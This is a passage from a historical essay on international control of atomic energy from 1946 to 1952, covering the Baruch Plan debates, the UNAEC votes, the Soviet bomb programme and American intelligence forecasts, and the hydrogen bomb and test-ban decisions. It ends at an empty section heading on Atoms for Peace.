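Baruch met Wallace and tried to get him to correct the letter, but Wallace did not believe he had misunderstood the plan. On 2 October Baruch called a press conference. He described Wallace's account as "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. He also accused Wallace of causing "confusion and division among our people", as The Harvard Crimson reported. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the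 impasse.

Baruch was right that Wallace had misdescribed who would decide when to move from one stage to the next. Under the American proposal, the treaty would govern the stages. Once the United States had ratified it, the American government would have had no legal right to learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw. In this respect, the American plan already contained what Wallace was asking for.

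Wallace was right that the plan put the uranium survey near the beginning and the disposal of American bombs at the end. A treaty could not physically prevent the United States from stopping in between. Baruch himself had told the commission that promises to give up weapons were worthless without a way to enforce them. The Soviet government could say the same of the American promise, since nobody could force the only atomic power to keep it.

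### What the scientists agreed on

With the political talks stuck, Committee 2 asked the commission's Scientific and Technical Committee on 31 July whether effective control of atomic energy was possible. A week later, Committee 2 suspended its own meetings until it had an answer. Twelve scientists, one from each country on the commission, met almost every day in August. They kept strictly to technical matters and adopted their report unanimously on 26 September.

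The scientists found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. They did not conclude that any particular system would work, and they recommended none. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete", which made most of its conclusions hypothetical. The reservation was reasonable, because nearly all the information came from what the United States had chosen to publish.

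The delegates and their experts then worked through the industry from the mine to the reactor, asking at each stage how someone might divert material to a bomb and how an inspector might prevent it. Committee 2 had unanimously agreed to this approach on 8 October. The experts met about twice a week from mid-October and finished a draft on 13 December.

The experts found mines fairly easy to guard. Inspectors would need access to everything, and equipment to weigh and analyse the ore for themselves, but the experts did not think an international agency had to own the mines.

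Enrichment plants were much harder to control. Inspectors usually check such a plant for theft by comparing the amount of uranium-235 that goes in with the amount that comes out, but measurements in 1946 were too unreliable to tell theft from ordinary error. Plutonium was just as difficult to track in reactors and extraction plants. The experts therefore wanted an international agency to manage the enrichment plants, most of the extraction plants and some of the reactors. They thought this would be necessary even if measurements greatly improved, because the work was dangerous in itself. For small research reactors, licences and periodic inspection would normally be enough.

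The experts also considered secret plants. They thought mines, reactors and enrichment plants had features that would help inspectors find them, but refineries would be harder to find. Once a country had the fissile material, inspectors would find it almost impossible to detect bomb-making, so control had to prevent anyone from building up an unauthorised stock.

The experts' finding that inspection alone could not make national enrichment plants safe gave the main idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report some support from outside the United States. It also conflicted with the Gromyko plan, because a ban without control of the plants would leave countries free to accumulate enriched uranium. But the evidence was mostly American, and the experts expressly did not consider whether any government would accept foreign managers.

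### The Soviet change on inspection

The discussion of safeguards put the Soviet delegation in an awkward position. One of its advisers, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, noticed this and wrote on 12 October to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Skobeltsyn thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject the whole idea of verification. He urged his government to take a more active part in the commission and drop its "passive defense".

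Stalin and Molotov changed their public position over the next few weeks. They worked out much of the change by telegram, because Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, explains that historians can read such exchanges only because the two men were apart, since they normally settled such matters in conversation.

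On 27 October Molotov sent Stalin a four-point proposal on disarmament, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control" of atomic energy was necessary. Molotov presented his proposal to the General Assembly on 29 October. None of its four points mentioned international control. He denounced the Baruch Plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly, and warned that the monopoly would not last and that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

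American delegates attacked this omission. Molotov reported this to Stalin on 7 November and suggested a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special bodies to carry out inspections. Stalin approved it two days later. His main comment was that atomic energy inspectors should be separate from general disarmament inspectors, because only the atomic energy work would be permanent. In late November, Stalin approved a slightly revised version.

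The Soviet government now publicly accepted that foreign inspectors would have some permanent role in atomic energy, whereas in July Gromyko had said that inspection was irreconcilable with sovereignty. American delegates could no longer truthfully accuse the Soviet government of rejecting the principle of inspection.

The Soviet position on the order of the stages had hardly changed. Molotov still described the ban as the most urgent task, and the fifth point did not specify whether inspectors would start work before or after the United States destroyed its bombs. It also did not specify who would appoint the inspectors, or whether they could search for secret plants or only visit declared ones. Holloway's summaries of the cables give no sign that Stalin was ready to let an international body own or manage Soviet plants.

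The change left the scope of the veto unclear. "Within the system of the Security Council" might mean that the Council would have to approve each inspection, in which case the Soviet Union could block any it disliked. It could also mean only that inspectors would report to the Council, which would decide on punishment. The difference was important because a veto over inspections would make violations impossible to find, whereas if the veto covered only punishment, other countries would at least learn of them.

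On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution that both governments could support. The United States had submitted a draft, and on 3 December Stalin told Molotov to accept it as a basis and insist on certain changes. The final text included most of Molotov's wording. It called for a ban on atomic weapons and for control of atomic energy, with inspection to protect countries that complied. The control system would operate "within the framework of the Security Council", as the Soviet government wanted, but its special bodies would get their powers from the treaty that created them. A treaty could therefore let the inspectors work without the Council's permission.

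The resolution was probably as close as the two sides came in 1946, but its wording avoided their main disagreement. It asked for a "draft convention or conventions", so the United States could expect a single treaty in which the ban depended on control, and the Soviet Union could expect a ban first and a second treaty afterwards. Molotov had made the change in response to American criticism. This does not show whether Stalin would have let inspectors in, which historians still dispute.

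### The vote of 30 December

On 13 November the commission had decided to report to the Security Council by 31 December. Some of its members would leave at the end of the year, when their terms on the Council expired. A split had looked likely since the summer. According to State Department minutes of a meeting on 22 August, Searls had warned that the commission might be unable to agree on a report.

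On 5 December Baruch submitted the findings and recommendations he wanted in the report. The commission approved the principles behind them on 20 December and told a working committee to make the wording consistent with the Assembly's new resolution. Gromyko refused to discuss the text. The Polish delegate took part, but maintained that a report was useless until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on principles.

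The working committee could not agree on the veto, even without the Soviet delegate. On 30 December it sent the full commission a draft with the disputed passages listed separately. One stated that no government could use a veto to obstruct inspection, and another that no legal right, "by veto or otherwise", should protect a deliberate violator from punishment. The final report included both passages.

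The report followed the Baruch Plan in most respects. It recommended a single treaty that would ban atomic weapons and set up a strong international agency, with free access for its inspectors and punishment for violators. It did not require the agency to own mines. It recommended that the treaty contain a full schedule of stages and that the UNAEC itself decide when countries had completed one stage and could begin the next.

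This last recommendation partly met Wallace's criticism, because the United States would not be the sole judge of whether to continue. But it would not have reassured the Soviet government much. The Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered in the UNAEC, and if the United States had claimed that the controls were not yet good enough for it to give up its bombs, most of the members would probably have agreed.

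The commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and sent it to the Security Council the next day. Some accounts wrongly place this vote in the Security Council or describe it as a Soviet veto, but no veto existed in the UNAEC. The Soviet Union did not veto the commission's work in the Security Council until 1948.

Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The result showed that most of the commission's members preferred the American plan to the Soviet one. But under the report's recommendations, the system could start only after every country needed for its success, plainly including the Soviet Union, had ratified the treaty.

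## The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

On 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC voted for the American plan, physicists in Moscow started the first Soviet reactor. The commission kept discussing international control until the end of July 1949. A month later the Soviet Union tested a bomb, while American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

### The American stockpile

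For most of its monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Some writers use the higher figures in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that kept its own count.

| Year | Official count | NRDC count |
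|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The counts probably differ mainly because they refer to different times of year. Every official figure from 1946 to 1959 falls between NRDC's figures for the previous year and the same year. For example, the official 50 for 1948 lies between NRDC's 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948. This pattern would be expected if the government counted in the middle of the year and NRDC at the end. Neither table gives a date, so this is only an inference. The difference in timing also cannot explain the gap for 1945, because the United States had not yet tested a bomb by the middle of that year.

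In the spring of 1947 the American stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Production then rose from 4 bombs in 1947 to 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 helped by proving designs that needed less fissile material.

Military planners wanted far more bombs than the United States had. In September 1945 General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves an estimate that destroying the Soviet capacity for war would take at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. Groves thought this excessive, since he expected one bomb to put most cities out of action and Norstad's staff had allowed about three. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a joint plan from early 1946 to drop 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The planners had no reliable information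 about the stockpile and wrongly assumed that bombs were plentiful, when there were somewhere between two and nine.

By early 1949, the Trojan war plan required 133 bombs for 70 industrial centres, including eight for Moscow. The official count of American bombs for that year is 170, so the United States had as many bombs as its planners wanted to drop only near the end of its monopoly.

### The Soviet programme from 1940 to 1945

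Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, studied papers from 1939 and 1940 and judged that Soviet nuclear physics was then as advanced as any country's. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in 1940, but most of its work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

The Soviet government restarted its work on fission in the autumn of 1942. Its spies had reported on the British project, and the physicist Georgy Flyorov had written to Stalin that American and British journals no longer published anything about fission, which suggested secret research. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow. His programme stayed small for the rest of the war, partly because he had hardly any uranium.

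Stalin made the bomb a national priority only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 a decree put a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of the programme. Beria could call on factories, money and prison labour on a scale no American official could have matched in peacetime.

He also had information from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Two Americans at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also passed on information. Kurchatov's team copied the American bomb for its first test. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better one, but they knew the American design worked, and failing Beria would have been dangerous.

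The Smyth Report, the published account of the Manhattan Project, also helped the Soviet program. It described the methods that had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, so Soviet planners could tell which ones were worth building plants for. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a ball of plutonium with ordinary explosives until it can sustain a fast chain reaction, but Fuchs gave the Soviets that information.

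Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. Without it, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951. Espionage spared Kurchatov experiments that others had already done, but he still had to obtain uranium.

### The contest for uranium ore

Groves tried to keep other countries from getting the ore needed to build a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he first had his staff locate the ore by going through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiling information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, or the rights to them, around the world. The following year Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine. To hide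 the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium, but only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost did not matter. Russia and Argentina had the rest of those deposits, though Groves thought that Russia probably could not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, makes the broader claim that the Trust held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and others give the same figure.

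Stalin disregarded them. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the United States had ore that was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Soviet geologists found promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan, but the sites were remote, and building roads and housing for the mines would take years. At first most of the ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams had also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, enough to supply an early reactor. At Elektrostal, near Moscow, a group of German specialists under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl turned uranium into metal for reactor fuel. By 1948 the mines were producing enough for a large programme.

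The shortage of ore did hold the Soviet Union back, and Gordin considers it one of the main causes of delay, along with damaged heavy industry. But buying up the rich deposits could only make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and the Soviet government was willing to pay the extra cost.

### From the first reactor to the test

At a meeting with Stalin in 1946, Kurchatov said that his team had chosen a graphite reactor for speed, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The alternative used heavy water, which is difficult to produce in quantity. The small graphite reactor that started on Christmas Day 1946 proved that Soviet physicists could run a chain reaction. A much larger one, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, began working in June 1948 and made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

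The Soviet team exploded its atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Beria telephoned an observer elsewhere on the test site who had seen the American explosions at Bikini, and asked whether this one looked the same. He then rang Stalin with the news. Stalin, who had his own man at the site, answered, "I know already" (*How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Invention & Technology).

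The Soviet government did not announce the test because it did not want to give the United States a reason to build more bombs. It did not know that the US Air Force had been flying aircraft with filters that could catch radioactive dust. On 3 September one of these aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska, picked up traces. Burr recounts that the head of the CIA, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a first report on 9 September. Further flights and laboratory analysis confirmed the test, and Truman told the public about it on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949).

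### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Almost everyone who predicted when the Soviet Union would have the bomb was wrong, and most expected it later than it came. Gordin has collected many of the forecasts, and Steury has collected those of the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), a group of analysts that became part of the CIA in 1947.

| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
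| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| ORE | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| ORE | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
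| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Bush and Conant had written to Stimson in 1944 that they expected the American lead to last only three or four years, which was more accurate than nearly all of these estimates. According to War on the Rocks, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

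Groves had more secret information than anyone, yet his forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb were among the worst. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates. Physicists thought the physics was the hard part, and they respected the Soviet colleagues they had met before the war. Groves expected industry to be the greater obstacle, and he knew how much of the world's ore he had tied up. He was right about the obstacles but misjudged how far Stalin would sacrifice everything else to overcome them.

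Many forecasters also left unclear what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to a first test, to a working reactor, or to a stock of bombs that could reach American cities. Gordin points out that people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Agreement on the number reassured people, although forecasters had different and sometimes contradictory reasons for it.

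#### The uranium error

The intelligence analysts started with a fairly good range, but their later revisions made it less accurate. Soviet scientists no longer published anything useful, so ORE estimated the country's uranium supply, mainly from prewar geological surveys, and calculated how many reactors it could support.

In the winter of 1946–47 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, provided much better evidence. The plant had begun to make very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. It was shipping 30 tons a month, whereas the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. By mid-1947 he had produced documents showing three railway wagons of it going to Riehl's plant at Elektrostal. Wartime aerial photographs supported his account of the works.

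The analysts calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they wrote that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors. But they believed the country had too little ore for such a project. They trusted the ore estimate over the evidence of the calcium shipments and concluded that the programme was going badly.

The same June report included a worst case, in which the Soviets already had a small reactor running, like the one American scientists had started in December 1942, and went on at the American pace. That gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. The United States had taken about 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, and the Soviet Union took 32, so the calculation was nearly exact. The predicted date was wrong mainly because the Soviet reactor had started in December 1946,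 five months earlier than the analysts supposed.

American experience was an excellent guide to the Soviet timetable, although Steury argues that it was a poor one. The analysts went wrong by treating the timetable it implied as an extreme possibility. Steury's argument about espionage is stronger, because ORE believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

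American intelligence did not correct its forecast of the first Soviet bomb when new evidence arrived. In July 1948 the CIA acknowledged to Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might eventually build but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first. A year later the government's atomic intelligence committee had proof of a large heavy-water programme. A note published by the National Security Archive explains that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. However, the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

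ORE repeated the mid-1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. Hillenkoetter then told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". This was true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but the test came almost four years before the date it had called most probable. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, says the Soviets built their bomb in half the time predicted.

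Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, was blunter than his chief, Hillenkoetter. He complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" and blamed ore estimates that rested entirely on geological reasoning.

### Why the monopoly won few concessions

Byrnes went to the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make Molotov easier to deal with, but Molotov made no concessions and the meeting ended without agreement. The Soviet Union still had no bomb when the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or when Stalin blocked the land routes to West Berlin that June.

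One reason is that the threat was hard to believe. Few governments would expect the United States to destroy Moscow over the make-up of the Romanian cabinet. Until September 1948, Truman had not settled whether his forces could plan on using the bomb in a war. The Army had also sent most of its soldiers home, so Washington had few options between a protest and an atomic attack. During the Berlin crisis the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs.

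Soviet leaders may also have known how weak the threat was. Fuchs had told them roughly how much fissile material the American plants were making. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet spy who was in Washington until 1948, had access to information about the Combined Development Trust.

The Soviet Union could have retaliated by using its army to occupy much of western Europe. American planners drafting a war plan called Pincher counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 more from Soviet allies, against 17 on the Western side. They expected to lose most of the continent, whatever their bombers did to Soviet cities.

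Stalin also had reason not to look frightened, because one concession under threat would have invited more threats. His officials belittled the monopoly in public, and in November 1947 Molotov mocked Americans who put their faith in the secret of the bomb, which he said had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin reads such hints as an attempt to deter an American attack, which would mean the Soviet government took the bomb more seriously than it pretended.

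The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from starting a war. He never tried to stop the Berlin airlift by shooting down aircraft, although he could have had other reasons for that. Burr offers some later evidence of restraint: Stalin agreed to support a North Korean invasion of the South only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, when he was also more confident of the Communist bloc's strength. But there is no sign that the monopoly persuaded him to open Soviet uranium mines to foreigners.

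### Proposals for preventive war

Some Americans thought the United States should destroy Soviet atomic plants, or threaten to, while it had the only bombs. Such an attack would have been a preventive war, one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country it did not fully trust build atomic weapons, and would destroy the means of making them if one tried. He was describing a policy of pure self-interest, and the government did not adopt it.

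The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known civilian to argue for something similar. In 1946 he wrote that Western countries should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority that controlled atomic weapons, and should be prepared to go to war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. Russell denied for some years afterwards that he had proposed this, then acknowledged it in a 1959 BBC interview.

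Russell wanted the same result as Baruch and was willing to use force to get it. But the American stockpile in 1946 was a poor basis for an ultimatum. The United States had about nine bombs, few aircraft able to carry them, and no sure way of stopping the Soviet army if Stalin refused. An agreement accepted under threat would also have needed inspectors inside a hostile country for decades. The threat could have been more effective by 1949, when the United States had many more bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own.

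Air Force officers also debated preventive war. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the atomic bombers, wrote that an American attack "would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war". His successor, Curtis LeMay, told a conference that the United States did not have to wait for the first blow, but added that he did not mean it should attack Russia tomorrow. LeMay was describing pre-emption, or striking when an enemy is about to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes both men.

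No president adopted preventive war. Many Americans would have thought it monstrous to kill hundreds of thousands of people in a country that had not attacked them and had recently been an ally. American intelligence also did not know where the main Soviet plants were, so bombers could have destroyed cities and missed the bomb programme. The forecasts gave the government a further reason to wait, because they suggested it had four or more years of safety.

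### The UNAEC from 1947 to its deadlock

On 10 March 1947 the Security Council asked the UNAEC for a second report. On 11 June Gromyko presented the first detailed Soviet proposals for control. Countries would keep their own mines and plants. An international commission would inspect these periodically, check their records, and carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. It could recommend action to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

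These proposals gave inspectors far more to do than anything Gromyko had offered in 1946. But they did not satisfy the majority, because the commission's experts had already concluded that inspection alone could not make nationally run enrichment plants safe. Inspectors would also need grounds for suspicion before they could search for a secret plant. The Soviet government still wanted a treaty banning the bomb to come before the treaty on control.

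In September 1947 the majority answered with a second report, which the Soviet Union voted against. It described the proposed agency's powers in more detail. The agency would own all mined uranium and thorium, and would own and run the dangerous plants. The treaty would divide these plants among countries by quota, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted when they wrote of a strategic balance. The plan was now more complete but no easier for Moscow to accept. That same month the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, presented their governments' opposing positions to the General Assembly on consecutive days.

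In its third report, in May 1948, the commission said it had reached an impasse and recommended that it stop work. In June the United States asked the Security Council to approve all three reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan on 4 November, expressed deep concern at the impasse, and asked the commission to continue.

The Soviet Union changed its position on timing in the autumn of 1948, when Vyshinsky proposed that governments sign the ban on atomic weapons and the treaty on control together, and that both take effect at the same time. On paper, this met the American complaint that a ban might never lead to control. But the bombs would become illegal on the first day, while inspectors would need months or years to start work. The controls he offered were still the ones the Soviet Union had proposed in June 1947.

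A proposal for production quotas also came up that autumn. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a draft directive of November 1948 instructing Soviet delegates to treat a quota as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. British and American officials disagreed. Limiting production might have slowed both countries while they argued about ownership. But it would have left the United States with its existing bombs and the Soviet Union with a reactor that had been making plutonium for only five months.

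The commission met again in 1949, repeated the old arguments, and suspended its work at the end of July.

### How much time there was

The American atomic monopoly lasted a little over four years, but Baruch presented his plan only 38 months before the Soviet test, and serious bargaining over it ended within seven months.

The start-up of the Chelyabinsk reactor in June 1948 may have mattered more for the kind of control Baruch proposed than the Soviet bomb test of August 1949. Until then the Soviet Union had no large reactor for an international agency to take over and no significant stock of plutonium to declare. Once the reactor was running, inspectors would have had to check how much plutonium it had already made, since they could hardly hope to detect a bomb made from plutonium they had missed. If so, governments had about two years from Baruch's speech to agree on the treaty, ratify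 it and get inspectors to the Urals.

After the test, the United States and the Soviet Union could still have made other agreements, such as one to limit their arsenals while the Soviet Union had almost no bombs. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

American policymakers expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1946 most of their estimates ranged from five to twenty years, and in the summer of 1949 the official estimate was still four more years. A better forecast would have given them a reason to hurry, but not necessarily to compromise. In December 1945, for example, Senator Vandenberg wrote that Russia might have the bomb in perhaps two years, yet he was among the senators who objected to giving away any information before safeguards were in place.

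## Nuclear agreements after the monopoly, 1949 to 1970

The United States and the Soviet Union reached no agreement on controlling atomic weapons while only the United States had them. Three important agreements took effect between 1957 and 1970: the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a partial ban on nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet test of August 1949 therefore did not make all agreement impossible. But none of the three put mines or bomb plants under international ownership, and the two countries already had about 6,000 warheads between them when the first took effect.

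Before any of this, both governments had to decide whether to build a weapon that neither yet had.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which nuclei of heavy forms of hydrogen join and release energy. American physicists had been discussing the weapon, which they called the "Super", since the war, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make one. That November the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the nuclear programme, put the question of whether to develop it to Truman. Its report, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), described a bomb that could obliterate 100 or more square miles.

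The Atomic Energy Commission had already consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the committee estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Once fusion had started, adding more fuel would make the explosion larger, and the bomb's size would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. None of the eight members present wanted an all-out effort to build it.

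Members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed about what the United States should promise regarding the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the country to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought a bomb of this size could only be for killing vast numbers of civilians. They argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built and used a hydrogen bomb. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

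The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work "even without control machinery", because a country could not be confident of its design without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test. American aircraft had picked up dust from the first Soviet atomic test eight weeks earlier.

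McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The five commissioners split three to two against the weapon, and Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, could not see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back, and Bundy finds that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave a solid reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be intolerable. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when the advisers said yes, he decided to go ahead.

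Bundy thinks this was the right answer to the question Truman was given, but that it was the wrong question. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson studied the Fermi–Rabi proposal or that anyone asked the two physicists to explain it further. The government kept the debate secret, and Truman wanted to decide before it became public. The bomb's supporters lobbied hard, while the advisers did not lobby because they respected the secrecy rules. Senator McMahon, one of the keenest supporters, had his committee's staff study how the hydrogen bomb would affect international control, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) published the result only after Truman had decided.

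### The 1952 proposal to postpone the first test

In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy head of the CIA. By then American physicists had found a hydrogen bomb design that looked likely to work, and the first test was due in November.

Bush raised the idea of a mutual promise not to test at a meeting on 6 May. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he presented it as an illustration, not a firm proposal. The promise would show whether the Soviets kept their word without inspections of their territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that it would undermine the main American argument, that disclosure and verification had to come before disarmament.

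The panel took up the idea. In a paper that reached Acheson around September, it argued that a successful American test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and make them work harder to build one. The United States and its allies also had more large cities for such a bomb to destroy, and the United States was far enough ahead in atomic bombs to wait safely.

Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, answered that the Soviets might use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect tests from outside the Soviet Union. Acheson and the new Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed the panel's proposal at a meeting in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. The proposal never reached Truman. On 1 November the United States exploded its first full hydrogen device, with a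 yield of 10.4 megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Some writers call this a missed chance. Bundy makes the case in The New York Review of Books, though he had been the panel's executive secretary and was a friend of Oppenheimer. He argues that a test ban could prevent hydrogen bombs only if it came before the first test. A ban would also have avoided the problem of stages that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Neither country had the weapon, so neither would have had to give anything up first. Nor would either have had to let foreigners onto its territory.

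Nitze's fear of Soviet cheating was reasonable, but cheating would probably not have been a disaster. The physicist Herbert York, whose work Bundy cites, compared the actual tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen test and caught up in time. The political damage would have been greater, because no president would have wanted to explain how the Soviets had got ahead.

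The ban Bundy imagines, on test explosions that involve fusion, would also have been harder to draft than he suggests. The General Advisory Committee strongly favoured "boosters", atomic bombs that use a little fusion to improve the explosion, and expected to test one in 1951. The two governments would have had to agree on how much fusion to allow, and perhaps to judge the amount from a few particles of dust.

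The greatest uncertainty is whether Stalin would have agreed, since nobody asked the Soviets. The panel's own evidence was discouraging. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952) enclosed minutes of a June meeting at which an unnamed specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay the American weapon. He thought it clear that the Soviets would go on to build their own in any case.

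### The end of the UNAEC

The UN Atomic Energy Commission never resolved its 1949 deadlock. In January 1950 the Soviet Union walked out of the private talks that had replaced its meetings, because the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the civil war. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which would also deal with conventional forces. The Assembly decided that the majority's plan for international ownership would remain the basis for discussion until someone proposed a better one.

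The new commission soon returned to the dispute about stages. The United States proposed five stages for disclosing and verifying armaments. By May, according to the State Department minutes, France wanted three and British officials had talked of eight.

American advisers were already considering something less ambitious. The specialist on the Soviet Union who spoke to Oppenheimer's panel in June told it to look for the minimum that would give some real safety, even if it fell well short of total security. He also thought the Soviet government had seriously underestimated the power of atomic weapons immediately after the war. If he was right, Stalin had less reason in 1946 to make concessions to get international control than his successors had later.

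Each year of production also made a complete ban harder to verify. In May 1955 the Soviet government acknowledged in a disarmament proposal that a country could hide existing bombs from inspectors. American officials had reached a similar view.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

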